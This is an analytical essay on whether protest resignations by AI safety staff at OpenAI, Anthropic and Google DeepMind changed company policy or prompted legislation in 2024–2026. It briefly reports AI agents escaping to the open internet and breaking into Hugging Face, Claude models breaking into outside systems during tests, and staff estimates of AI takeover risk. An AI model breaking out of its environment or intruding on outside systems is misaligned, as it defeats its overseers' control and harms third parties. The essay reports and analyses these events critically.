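To judge whether a resignation led to a change, it helps to ask when the company decided on the change, what reason it gave, what other pressures favored it, and whether it lasted. If a board creates a safety committee a week after a resignation, the timing is consistent with the resignation having caused it, but the board may have planned the committee for months or may let it lapse within a year.

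### OpenAI in 2024

After Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever left in May 2024, OpenAI closed the Superalignment team they had led. Leike had wanted nearly the opposite, having complained that the team lacked computing power. Losing both leaders at once made the team easy to close. But for months OpenAI had been giving the team far less computing power than it had promised, so it might have closed the team before long even if they had stayed.

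On 28 May, eleven days after Leike's public complaint, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee to advise its board on critical safety decisions. The timing is consistent with a response to Leike, but the company had other reasons to act. Vox had just exposed the exit agreements that OpenAI then withdrew, and the board had been overhauling its governance since its failed attempt to remove Sam Altman the previous November. OpenAI also said it had begun training its next major model, which gave it another reason to show that its work was supervised.

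The committee was not very independent at first. The newsletter Obsolete lists Altman among the original members, along with other directors and five senior employees. By April 2025, only two of those five were still in the same or similar jobs. Altman had left the committee by September 2024, when OpenAI named Zico Kolter, a computer science professor on its board, as chair. The committee has lasted more than two years and oversees safety practices across OpenAI. The departures in spring 2024 probably led OpenAI to create it, or at least to create it sooner, though Leike had asked for resources rather than a committee.

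When Miles Brundage resigned in October 2024, OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team and moved its work to other departments. His resignation may not have caused the closure, because a company can tell a team about a planned closure long before the public hears of it. By Rosie Campbell's account, OpenAI told her before she resigned that it would dissolve her team, so the planned closure helped cause her resignation.

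OpenAI set up another team, Mission Alignment, in the autumn of 2024. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it Superalignment's successor. OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment in February 2026, after 16 months. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, did not resign until July, so his departure can't explain the closure.

### Spreading safety work across OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI merged the leadership of its safety and research teams. Mark Chen, the research chief, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after the restructuring, and Saachi Jain became interim head. According to The Next Web, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

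Chen argued that the merger would strengthen safety work by giving it "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. A separate team may see a model only when it is nearly finished, when a delay is most expensive. Safety researchers who work alongside the people training the model can catch problems earlier, when they are easier to fix.

Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay or block a product. Its head reports to someone who is also responsible for finishing the next model.

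The two sides are partly talking about different jobs. Finding and fixing flaws probably goes better when done close to the engineers. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is more like an audit, and few investors would trust an auditor who reported to the manager being audited. A company could merge the first job into research and keep the second separate. OpenAI's board committee may provide some of that separation, but its members don't work alongside the researchers every day.

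A month later, in August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks. According to a correction in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied the report, but the newspaper did not withdraw it. The disagreement is mostly about the word "disbanded". In both accounts, senior people in existing teams handle separate subjects, such as biological risks and cyberattacks. OpenAI added that they all report to Jain.

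No protest resignation seems to have prompted this change. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at OpenAI and moved to work on AI that improves itself. OpenAI had also described a similar arrangement in April 2025, after the previous head of Preparedness had quietly moved to a job in healthcare AI. A spokesperson told Obsolete then that several teams shared the work, under an internal committee chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. OpenAI later went back to having a named head, hired Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, and changed the arrangement again after about five months. Agarwal left that July. These changes look more like frequent reorganisation than a response to critics.

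Commercial pressure is another explanation for the changes in 2026. OpenAI was preparing to list its shares, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. The heads of revenue and applications left within weeks of Heidecke, and a source told Axios that the company was finally clearing out underperforming leaders. A reshuffle that broad was clearly about more than safety, although safety staff may still have lost influence.

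The Next Web suggests watching whether OpenAI announces the next pause itself or someone else discovers the problem first. By that standard, the new structure has done reasonably well. In early August, OpenAI slowed the release of a model whose hacking abilities had reached what it called a critical threshold. Around the end of September, it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed the company's own tests. Someone at OpenAI could evidently still stop a launch. Chen's argument also implies that OpenAI should start finding such problems earlier in development, but we can't tell from two postponed launches whether it has.

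### OpenAI after Coxon and Robinson

On 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, OpenAI gave a board seat to Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) noted that AI leaders were warning at the time that progress was outpacing safety. The timing is almost certainly a coincidence, because OpenAI could hardly have negotiated the terms of the appointment overnight. Christiano works for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models, and has agreed to stay out of all the center's work on OpenAI and on model evaluations.

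Christiano also has less power than the first reports suggested. He has a vote on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and a seat on its safety committee, but he is only a non-voting observer on the company's own board. Still, he led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, so the appointment brought back a former safety leader and gave him more authority over the company than most of those who stayed. He had built up his standing during five years outside the company, without protesting publicly.

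David Robinson's call for layers of backup and slower planning appeared on 3 October. According to Constantin, an OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. These steps are close to what Robinson asked for, but the spokesperson described work already under way, and the summer's break-ins had given OpenAI ample reason to start it.

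Two later events are just as hard to credit to Robinson. OpenAI's disclosure of incidents on 16 October followed a promise it had made before his essay appeared. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Such limits would be a large change, but the proposal is for the whole industry and doesn't address Robinson's complaint about the pace of launches inside OpenAI. Two months is also a short time to change a culture, so it is too early to judge his essay's effect fairly.

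### The Pentagon contracts

Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in July 2026 after failing to stop its contract with the Pentagon. There is no public sign that his departure changed the contract. Sofia Liguori resigned over the same agreement in October, and Biddle describes Google's military work as ongoing, so Google had evidently not cancelled the contract. Google could have tightened the terms privately, since the contract covers classified work. But it would have had good reason to tell staff about any concession to its critics, and Liguori, who was on staff until October, would probably have heard.

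Staff pressure can sway Google, which dropped a Pentagon drone contract after employee protests in 2018. But Turner resigned after Google had signed an agreement with the government, so giving in would have meant breaking it. He and Liguori also left separately, three months apart.

OpenAI changed its Pentagon agreement before Caitlin Kalinowski resigned, so her resignation can't have caused the change. On 2 March 2026, five days before she announced her departure, Altman said the company was adding language to rule out the intentional use of its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. Kalinowski may have argued for this inside the company, in which case her arguments had some effect. Many other people were pressing for the same thing, including customers who were deleting ChatGPT and employees who had signed an open letter.

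She objected to how hastily OpenAI had announced the deal, and amending the contract could not address that objection. A slower procedure for approving the next military agreement would, but if OpenAI has adopted one, it has not widely publicized it.

### Anthropic's reply to Coxon

By the day after Coxon's post, Anthropic had not responded as a company, though some of its researchers were publicly agreeing with him. It then defended its safeguards in a short statement. On 12 September, four days after the post, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) described the essay as a call for AI companies to slow down and noted that Altman supported the idea of a voluntary slowdown.

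The essay opened with two of the fears that Coxon had raised or that lay behind his post: AI that improves itself, "including at Anthropic", and the swarm of OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. But Amodei and Coxon wanted different things, as paddo shows by comparing the two texts. Coxon had suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon thought that no private company should launch the final stage of AI development on its own authority. Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic would set its own pace and invite outside evaluators to watch.

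Amodei could have written the essay in the four days after Coxon resigned, especially as he had already written several long ones on the subject. But the July letter from AI developers' employees shows that the idea was older than the resignation. Huamani reported that Anthropic had also said, shortly before Coxon left, that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Coxon may have affected when the essay appeared or how many people read it, but there is little evidence that he changed what Amodei thought.

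### The training delay

On 30 November, in an essay he presented as part two of an earlier one, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Paddo's September conclusion that Amodei's agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing" now looks less secure.

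*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main paragraph of Amodei's statement. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training the next generation of models. He said the delay was mainly meant to give the company time to improve its models' alignment and the security of their weights, the files that contain a trained model. He added that no safety or security incident had led to the decision, nor any credible concern that one had occurred.

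Amodei's denial deserves some weight, because a company about to sell shares to the public would take a serious legal risk by lying in writing about a security incident. But he denied only that an incident was the direct reason for the delay. The summer's break-ins could still have persuaded Anthropic that its old standard was too low. The denial also doesn't cover whether a resignation influenced the decision. If one had, a chief executive would have little reason to say so, because that might encourage others to leave.

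The announcement came twelve weeks after Coxon's post, and several other things could explain the announced delay. Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. In June, the White House had used national security powers to force two of Anthropic's newest models offline worldwide, according to The Next Web. OpenAI had stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August, and Altman's support for pacing made it less likely that a rival would exploit a pause. The coming share sale could have encouraged or discouraged a delay, since investors may dislike both delays and accidents.

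How much credit Coxon can claim for the delay depends on how likely Anthropic was to delay the training run anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a delay was 40 percent if he had stayed and 50 percent once he had resigned as he did. Assuming that his resignation could only have made a delay more likely, the chance that the delay depended on it is (50 − 40) / 50, or 20 percent. If the chance of a delay had he stayed was only 10 percent, that figure rises to 80 percent. Anthropic was already under a good deal of pressure, which reduces the credit he can claim.

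Part of the delay is also unrelated to Coxon's complaint. Better protection makes model weights harder to steal, but he was worried about what the developers themselves were building. The work on alignment is closer to his concern. He had also said that developers should stop racing, and Anthropic has now given up some time to its competitors. A reasonable guess is that his resignation and the public reaction to it made a gesture involving this kind of sacrifice somewhat more attractive to Anthropic, but that Anthropic could have made it without them.

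Opinions differ on how much the delay achieves. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction, but estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This figure may be so much shorter than six weeks partly because smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during the delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues on the group's behalf that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an international agreement. The delay runs until at least January, so it is too early to know whether the change will last.

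### Founding a rival

The departures with the largest effect on the industry happened before most of the public had heard of OpenAI. Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, had overseen the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the following year with several former colleagues. His exit was closer to a quiet departure than a protest resignation. OpenAI announced that the group's new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. Amodei has since said he thought building a company around his own vision would be more productive than continuing to argue against someone else's.

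Anthropic's strategy, which it calls a "Race to the Top", is to show that responsible practices are possible and use competition to spread them. In his November essay, Amodei gave an example from recruitment. When candidates accept a job because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

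This deals with the weakness Hirschman saw in exit, because the rejected company learns why it lost the person. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may exaggerate. Someone who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to say they chose it for its principles. The account is also Amodei's own, and the rejected companies might describe these conversations differently.

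Safety policies are a better test of Amodei's theory. Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI introduced its preparedness framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar document in May 2024. That order fits the theory, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written something similar without Anthropic's example. Outside researchers had been promoting such policies, and the British government had asked the leading developers to publish their safety plans before its AI summit in November 2023.

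Developers have also weakened some of their promises. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Steven Adler was broadly happy to see an update, but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Obsolete reports that he was referring to a dropped promise to test models after extra training in risky subjects such as bioengineering. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. If competition can spread strict policies, it may also spread looser ones.

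A new rival also gives other developers a reason to hurry. *The Atlantic* reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders rushed ChatGPT out in November 2022 partly because they had heard that Anthropic was building a chatbot. If that is right, people who had left OpenAI with worries about safety unintentionally helped cause the launch that set off the present race. Critics add that Anthropic's founders had already sped up AI development while at OpenAI by building GPT-3 and publishing research on how to improve models by making them larger. Defenders can reply that Google had comparable technology and would have become a serious competitor anyway. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic could set a good example from second place, without trying to lead.

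Later moves by safety staff to Anthropic had smaller effects, which are easier to trace. Leike continued his alignment research there, so the field did not lose his work when he left OpenAI. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who led alignment work, followed in August 2024, then left about six months later for a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. People also move the other way, as Scandinaro did. Each move helps one developer and hurts another, and total safety work grows only if the person gets more done in the new job. Leike probably did, if Anthropic gave him the computing power that OpenAI had withheld. Coxon, who made the same move, concluded within four months that Anthropic was in the same race as OpenAI.

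The table lists each departure, what the person wanted, and what the company did later. The last column gives a rating of how likely it is that the departure caused the change.

| Departure | What the person wanted | Later change | Causal link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2020–21 | To build a developer around their own approach to safety | Anthropic, whose rivals later adopted similar safety policies | Certain for the company, moderate for the policies |
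| Kokotajlo, April 2024 | Freedom to criticise OpenAI | OpenAI withdrew its exit agreements | Strong, through press coverage |
| Leike, May 2024 | More computing power and attention for safety | OpenAI closed his team | Moderate, and against his wishes |
| Leike, May 2024 | The same | OpenAI formed a board safety committee | Moderate |
| Brundage, October 2024 | Freedom to publish | OpenAI closed his team | Unclear, since the closure may have come first |
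| Sharma, February 2026 | Nothing specific | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | None visible |
| Kalinowski, March 2026 | More deliberation over the Pentagon deal | None known after she left | None visible |
| Turner, July 2026 | Red lines for government contracts | None known | None visible |
| Coxon, September 2026 | An end to the race | Amodei's first essay on pacing | Weak for its content, moderate for its timing |
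| Coxon, September 2026 | The same | Anthropic delayed training by at least six weeks | Weak to moderate |
| Robinson, October 2026 | Layers of backup and slower planning | OpenAI promised more outside testing and monitoring | Weak, since the work was already under way |
| Liguori, October 2026 | An end to military work | None known | None visible |

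## Do resignations move the public and legislators?

Legislators can force changes on an AI developer that a former employee can't, so a resignation that changes little inside a company may still matter if it prompts them to act. Jacob Coxon's resignation drew more than 70 million views within a day, according to PBS News Hour, and soon passed 100 million. Jan Leike's, in May 2024, drew about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's, in February 2026, drew 1 million in two days.

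*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people. That figure is probably too high, because X can count the same person more than once. People who viewed the posts also may not have agreed with them, or even read them to the end.

### Why Coxon's post spread

The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) attributes the response to Evan Hubinger, who led alignment work at Anthropic and backed Coxon within hours. Other colleagues followed, including the safety researcher Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". But in 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly told Leike he was right, and Leike's post still drew a small fraction of Coxon's audience. Some of Coxon's colleagues may also have spoken up because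 the post had already spread widely.

The summer's break-ins probably helped Coxon's post by giving readers a recent example of what losing control of AI might look like. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned the day before the post that the world was unprepared. Leike and Sharma wrote before the break-ins and Pachocki's warning.

Hostility to data centres also fits the timing. Lichtenberg cites three polling and tracking organisations that saw American opinion shift in February and March 2026 from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, 64 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about electricity prices. People angry about their electricity bills may be more willing to share bad news about the companies responsible, even if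 they don't believe that AI will kill everyone.

Chance may have played a large part too. In a 2006 experiment, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and two colleagues let thousands of people download songs by unknown bands. They divided some of the participants into eight groups and showed them how often others in their group had downloaded each song. The same song could be a hit in one group and do poorly in another. Quality mattered, since the best songs rarely failed completely and the worst rarely did well, but luck also had a large effect. Posts on X spread in a similar way, since people are more likely to see and share what others have already shared.

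Three posts are too few to separate these explanations. Coxon also wrote more bluntly about death than the other two and had arranged newspaper coverage in advance.

### Availability cascades

In 1999, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the "availability cascade", a process through which a fear can spread whether or not the evidence for it is good. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example. When one person voices a fear, others find it slightly more plausible, and some repeat it. The repetition makes the danger come to mind more easily, which persuades more people.

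A belief can keep spreading because people who know little about a subject reasonably treat other people's beliefs as evidence, and because some people with doubts keep quiet or join in to avoid seeming callous or foolish.

A simple model of the first pressure, with invented numbers, shows why a large following can be poor evidence for a warning. Suppose people decide one after another whether to endorse the warning. Each has a private hint that is right 60 percent of the time and can see all earlier decisions. The first person follows their own hint. The second makes the same choice as the first if their own hint agrees with it, and otherwise tosses a coin. If the first two choices match, the third person does best to copy them regardless of their own hint, and so does everyone after that. If the first two choices differ, they cancel out, and the process starts again with the next two people.

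Each pair agrees on the right answer 48 percent of the time and on the wrong one 28 percent, so the crowd ends up right in 48 / (48 + 28), or about 63 percent, of cases. A million endorsements are barely more reliable than one person's hint because almost everyone has copied the people before them.

True warnings can also set off cascades, so Coxon's wide reach isn't evidence against his warning either. But Hubinger's endorsement is stronger evidence than a stranger's repost, because Hubinger had seen Anthropic's research.

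The effect on public opinion is unknown. No widely reported poll asked Americans the same question about AI's dangers shortly before and shortly after 8 September. Even a clear shift would have been hard to attribute to Coxon alone, because Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all said within days that AI development should slow down.

### The response in Congress

Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but including a handful of Republicans, called for urgent action that week (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican whose committee oversees the department that houses the government's AI safety researchers, called the risk "scary as hell". Representative Anna Paulina Luna, also a Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Senator Bernie Sanders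 said that he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

Few of those who could act quickly seemed to be in a hurry. The House had four working days left before the November election, and its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to bring up a narrow bill on data centres. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. President Trump said he worried more about losing the AI race than about extinction, according to IT之家's *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026).

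The News International credits Coxon with getting Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune, to support the same Senate bill. The bill would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that pose a catastrophic risk. LaCasse (2026), relying on Semafor's anonymous sources, also describes the bill as largely motivated by the resignation.

But the bill was well advanced before Coxon resigned. On 30 July, Whitford (2026) reported that Klobuchar had promised to move it forward with Thune "immediately" after the August recess. The same day Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a report that the three senators had been close to proposing it but disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. Anthropic wanted the bill to require companies to disclose their systems' risks publicly. It also objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing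 power to seek injunctions.

Coxon may still have sped the bill up. Two days after his post, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the senators might introduce it the following week and that her sources thought it the only viable option before 2027, but Klobuchar had already promised to act around then. The momentum doesn't seem to have lasted. On 4 December, the newsletter Transformer counted three major proposals in Congress to regulate advanced AI. None of them was law, and this bill was not among them.

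One of the three came from Representative Lori Trahan, who had been working on the subject before Coxon's post. According to Semafor, a draft she released in June with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, already included independent safety audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Casar had already been pressing Anthropic too. In a letter of 2 September, published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), he complained that the company had not released the logs he had requested about its models' break-ins.

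Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* names the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, none of whom had just left a developer. The briefing came eight days after Coxon's post, which probably made senators more willing to attend, but Sanders was already worried about AI and may have planned it before the post.

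Companies and the White House also acted that month. The day after Coxon's post, OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. Rozen, reporting for Reuters, linked this to OpenAI's rogue agents and to the company's concern that AI could speed up its own development. In late September Trump, who had called fears about AI a "hoax", signed an agreement listing voluntary steps for the companies. It largely let them police themselves, so it was far weaker than anything Coxon had asked for.

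His warning and the company statements that followed also provoked some opposition. In early October, the Republican senator Bernie Moreno called Amodei's comments "panic-inducing" and accused him of taking an alarmist approach ahead of Anthropic's share sale (Stan, 2026).

### The New York City hearing

On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council, which was considering ten bills on AI. *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that all 51 members sat as a single committee for the first time since 2022. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* lists 106 speakers over ten hours.

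Coxon came voluntarily, while Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, appeared by video under subpoena. Coxon told the council that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". These are personal judgements, and the council had no way to check them.

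Some of the testimony was more specific. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at the companies he had worked for and that staff no longer check it very carefully. Kokotajlo said OpenAI had taken days to discover that its agents had reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face. Turner repeated his claim that Google had signed its Pentagon deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing his 25 pages of proposals. A council or a court could test all three claims by asking for the companies' records.

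OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent senior staff. SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena, and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, planned to go to court over it. Menin asked each company to quantify the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 percent because none was acceptable (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). Menin called this "flippant at best". Meta's Shane Cahill said he did not have the precise framework in front of him (BKReader, *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’*).

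Nobody can reliably calculate that number, so Dwyer's admission was reasonable. But if a company doesn't know whether the risk is 1 percent or 20, its assurance that it can control its models is harder to believe. Menin also asked whether the companies had liability insurance for a catastrophe, which should have been easier to answer. None of the four representatives could confirm that their companies had it, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that testified later that day.

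The hearing might well have taken place without Coxon. Menin had introduced a bill on AI governance in October 2024 (citymeetings.nyc, 2024). When the New York City Council announced that the companies would appear, it called this their first public testimony under oath since "recent incident reports". The city's public advocate, Jumaane Williams, published a report on AI in mid-September (NYC Public Advocate, 2026), which his office had presumably begun before Coxon resigned. Coxon probably contributed mainly by drawing national attention to a city hearing.

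### A reward for whistleblowers

Menin's most unusual proposal would give whistleblowers a share of the fines or penalties that AI companies pay after someone reports a violation. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) describes it alongside bills that would let people harmed by AI sue developers in some circumstances and require outside validation of some systems before their use in the city. WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* calls the reward a pilot and the first of its kind in the country.

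Menin linked the proposal to people like Coxon. In a statement quoted in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026), she said that whistleblowers were "why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI". That overstates their role, since OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the summer's break-ins. Coxon would have earned nothing under her bill, because he did not report a violation. The reward might still encourage someone who has evidence of one, as similar payments seem to have done for health care fraud, but how useful it is depends on whether there are AI rules for a company to break.

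In November, the council passed Menin's ban on surveillance pricing, in which companies use personal data to decide what to charge each customer. Uber was among the companies that argued against the ban (Tissera, 2026, *Julie Menin’s surveillance pricing ban passes the council*). By early December, however, no vote on the whistleblower reward had been widely reported.

| Measure | Under way before Coxon resigned? | Status in early December 2026 |
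|---|---|---|
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune's Senate bill | Yes, nearly ready in July | Not law, and missing from Transformer's list |
| Trahan's federal framework | Yes, in draft in June | Revised bill, not law |
| Sanders and Casar's pause bill | Unclear | Not law |
| Gallego's select committee | No sign of it | No sign that Congress has created it |
| New York's whistleblower reward | Unclear | Heard in October, no reported vote |
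| New York's right to sue and outside validation | Unclear | Heard in October, no reported vote |

Coxon is most likely to have influenced Sanders and Casar's bill and Gallego's committee, because their sponsors announced them in direct response to the alarm. Both were also among the least developed.

### Distant risks and present harms

Some critics worry that resignations like Coxon's draw attention to what AI might do one day and away from the harm it does now. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in a 2023 essay, *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, that AI can be dangerous without being superintelligent, and that people should worry about misuse of existing systems. Sofia Liguori, who resigned from Google DeepMind, seems to have had a similar priority, since she objected mainly to military work the company was already doing. Her resignation received far less attention than Coxon's. EPIC headed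 its account of the New York hearing with a call to address the harms already affecting New Yorkers.

The best direct test of this worry is three survey experiments that the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025. They showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people. Those who read about existential threats became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. Throughout, people worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

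Reading a few headlines is different from living through weeks of news dominated by one man's warning, and legislators' time is more limited than survey respondents' capacity for worry. The New York hearing gives some support to both sides. Coxon's remark about extinction made the headlines, but the council also discussed deepfakes and the effect of algorithms on jobs, and the bill it later passed dealt with the prices New Yorkers pay today.

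## Is leaving more effective than staying or threatening to leave?

An employee who resigns from an AI developer can speak more freely but no longer has a say in its decisions. The alternatives are to stay and argue, or to threaten to leave while the company can still change its decision.

### Who remains after the critics leave

Hirschman worried that when leaving is easy, an organisation loses the people who would have complained most effectively. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described a related effect in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007). Cults often become more fervent after a prophecy fails, and he suggested that this is partly because their membership changes. The members with the most doubts leave first, much as the fastest atoms escape from a cooling gas, and nobody is left to moderate the rest.

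Suppose ten people on a safety team rate their worry about a launch from 1 to 10, with one person at each number. The average is 5.5. If the three most worried people resign, the average falls to 4, although nobody has changed their mind. The person at 7, who used to sound moderate, is now the most worried person on the team and may become less outspoken. The replacements may also be less worried, since people who think a company is reckless rarely apply to work there.

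No published study seems to have followed the safety staff who stay at an AI developer after a colleague resigns in protest. The closest evidence comes from fast-food restaurants, where the organisational researchers David Krackhardt and Lyman Porter found in 1985 that employees who had been close to people who quit became more satisfied with the job and more committed to it. One possible reason is that they no longer had to listen to an unhappy friend. But a year later the same researchers reported that departures clustered among people in similar positions in the restaurants' social networks, which is consistent with some exits prompting others. Neither result transfers easily to AI developers, because restaurant staff had much less reason than AI researchers to argue about their employer's ethics.

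The AI cases are also mixed. Rosie Campbell left OpenAI partly because so many colleagues had gone, while Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks became more outspoken at Anthropic after Jacob Coxon quit. In August 2026, current and former Google DeepMind employees said that high-profile exits and the fight over defence contracts had left insiders wondering whether Google had "lost its way in the AI race", according to Fortune (2026). Their comments suggest low morale but don't show whether the people who stayed objected more or less than before.

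### The effectiveness trap

James Thomson worked on Asia policy at the State Department and the White House until 1966. Two years later, in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, he tried to explain why officials who doubted the war had gone along with it. One of his answers was the "effectiveness trap". Officials' influence depends on a reputation for being effective, which they can lose by arguing too hard against a policy. So they let one bad decision pass to keep their influence for a more important one, and when that decision comes, the same reasoning applies again. It also discourages them from resigning, because leaving would give up any chance, however small, of preventing something worse.

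Thomson also described how governments tame their dissenters. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, argued against escalating the war, and his colleagues came to treat him as the official devil's advocate. This allowed Ball to feel he had spoken up and his colleagues to feel they had listened, even as the escalation continued.

People who stay quiet can find it hard to tell whether they are in the trap. Someone who keeps quiet for three years and then stops a disaster was right to wait, but until then they behave just like someone who will never speak. Hirschman knew Thomson's essay and partly defended such people. He argued that when a government can do enormous harm, it helps to have some sensible officials still inside when the crisis comes, even if they have been spineless until then. But he expected the world to have too much of this spinelessness.

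One partial safeguard is for people to settle in advance which decision would make them object openly or leave, and to tell somebody. They can still change their minds later, but doing so without noticing will be harder.

### The threat that brought back Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, employees were signing a letter in which they threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, who as a director had voted to remove Altman. Jan Leike also said publicly that the board should resign. Within five days of his removal, Altman had a deal to return, with a mostly new board.

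Investors were also pressing for Sam Altman's return, so the employees' letter was not the only reason the board reinstated him. But the directors could hardly have refused, because OpenAI would have been worth little without its staff.

A collective threat to resign can work when a single exit doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a contract is worth $100 million to a company whose managers care only about money. Losing one researcher would cost the company $5 million, so one researcher couldn't change the decision even if managers were certain the threat was real. Losing a group of 30 who work closely together would cost $200 million. If the 30 threaten to resign over the contract and managers see a 60 percent chance that they mean it, the expected loss from signing is $120 million, and managers should turn the contract down. At 40 percent, the expected loss is $80 million, and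 they should sign.

Once the researcher has left, the company has lost the $5 million, and cancelling the contract would not get it back. After that, the resignation can affect managers' decisions only if it brings bad publicity or leads them to expect more resignations.

OpenAI's staff made a very credible threat to leave in 2023 because Microsoft had promised all of them jobs, so they would have lost little by leaving. They also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis endangered the sale.

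A threat to leave over safety would usually have neither advantage. Delaying a launch tends to make employees' shares less valuable, and a competitor has little reason to promise jobs to hundreds of people who think AI development is moving too fast. Staff might also find it harder to agree on how long a delay should last than on who should run the company. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used their power against a board whose formal duty was to put the company's mission ahead of its profits. The directors had not given safety as their reason for removing Altman, so the letter shows only that nearly all staff would threaten to leave when they had both personal loyalties and a financial reason to do so, not that they were indifferent to safety.

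### Google's drone contract

In 2017, Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google was only a subcontractor, but its executives hoped the small deal would help them win larger ones, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Google Staff AI Revolt Jeopardizes Pentagon Cloud Deals*. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the project in 2018, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and in October it dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract.

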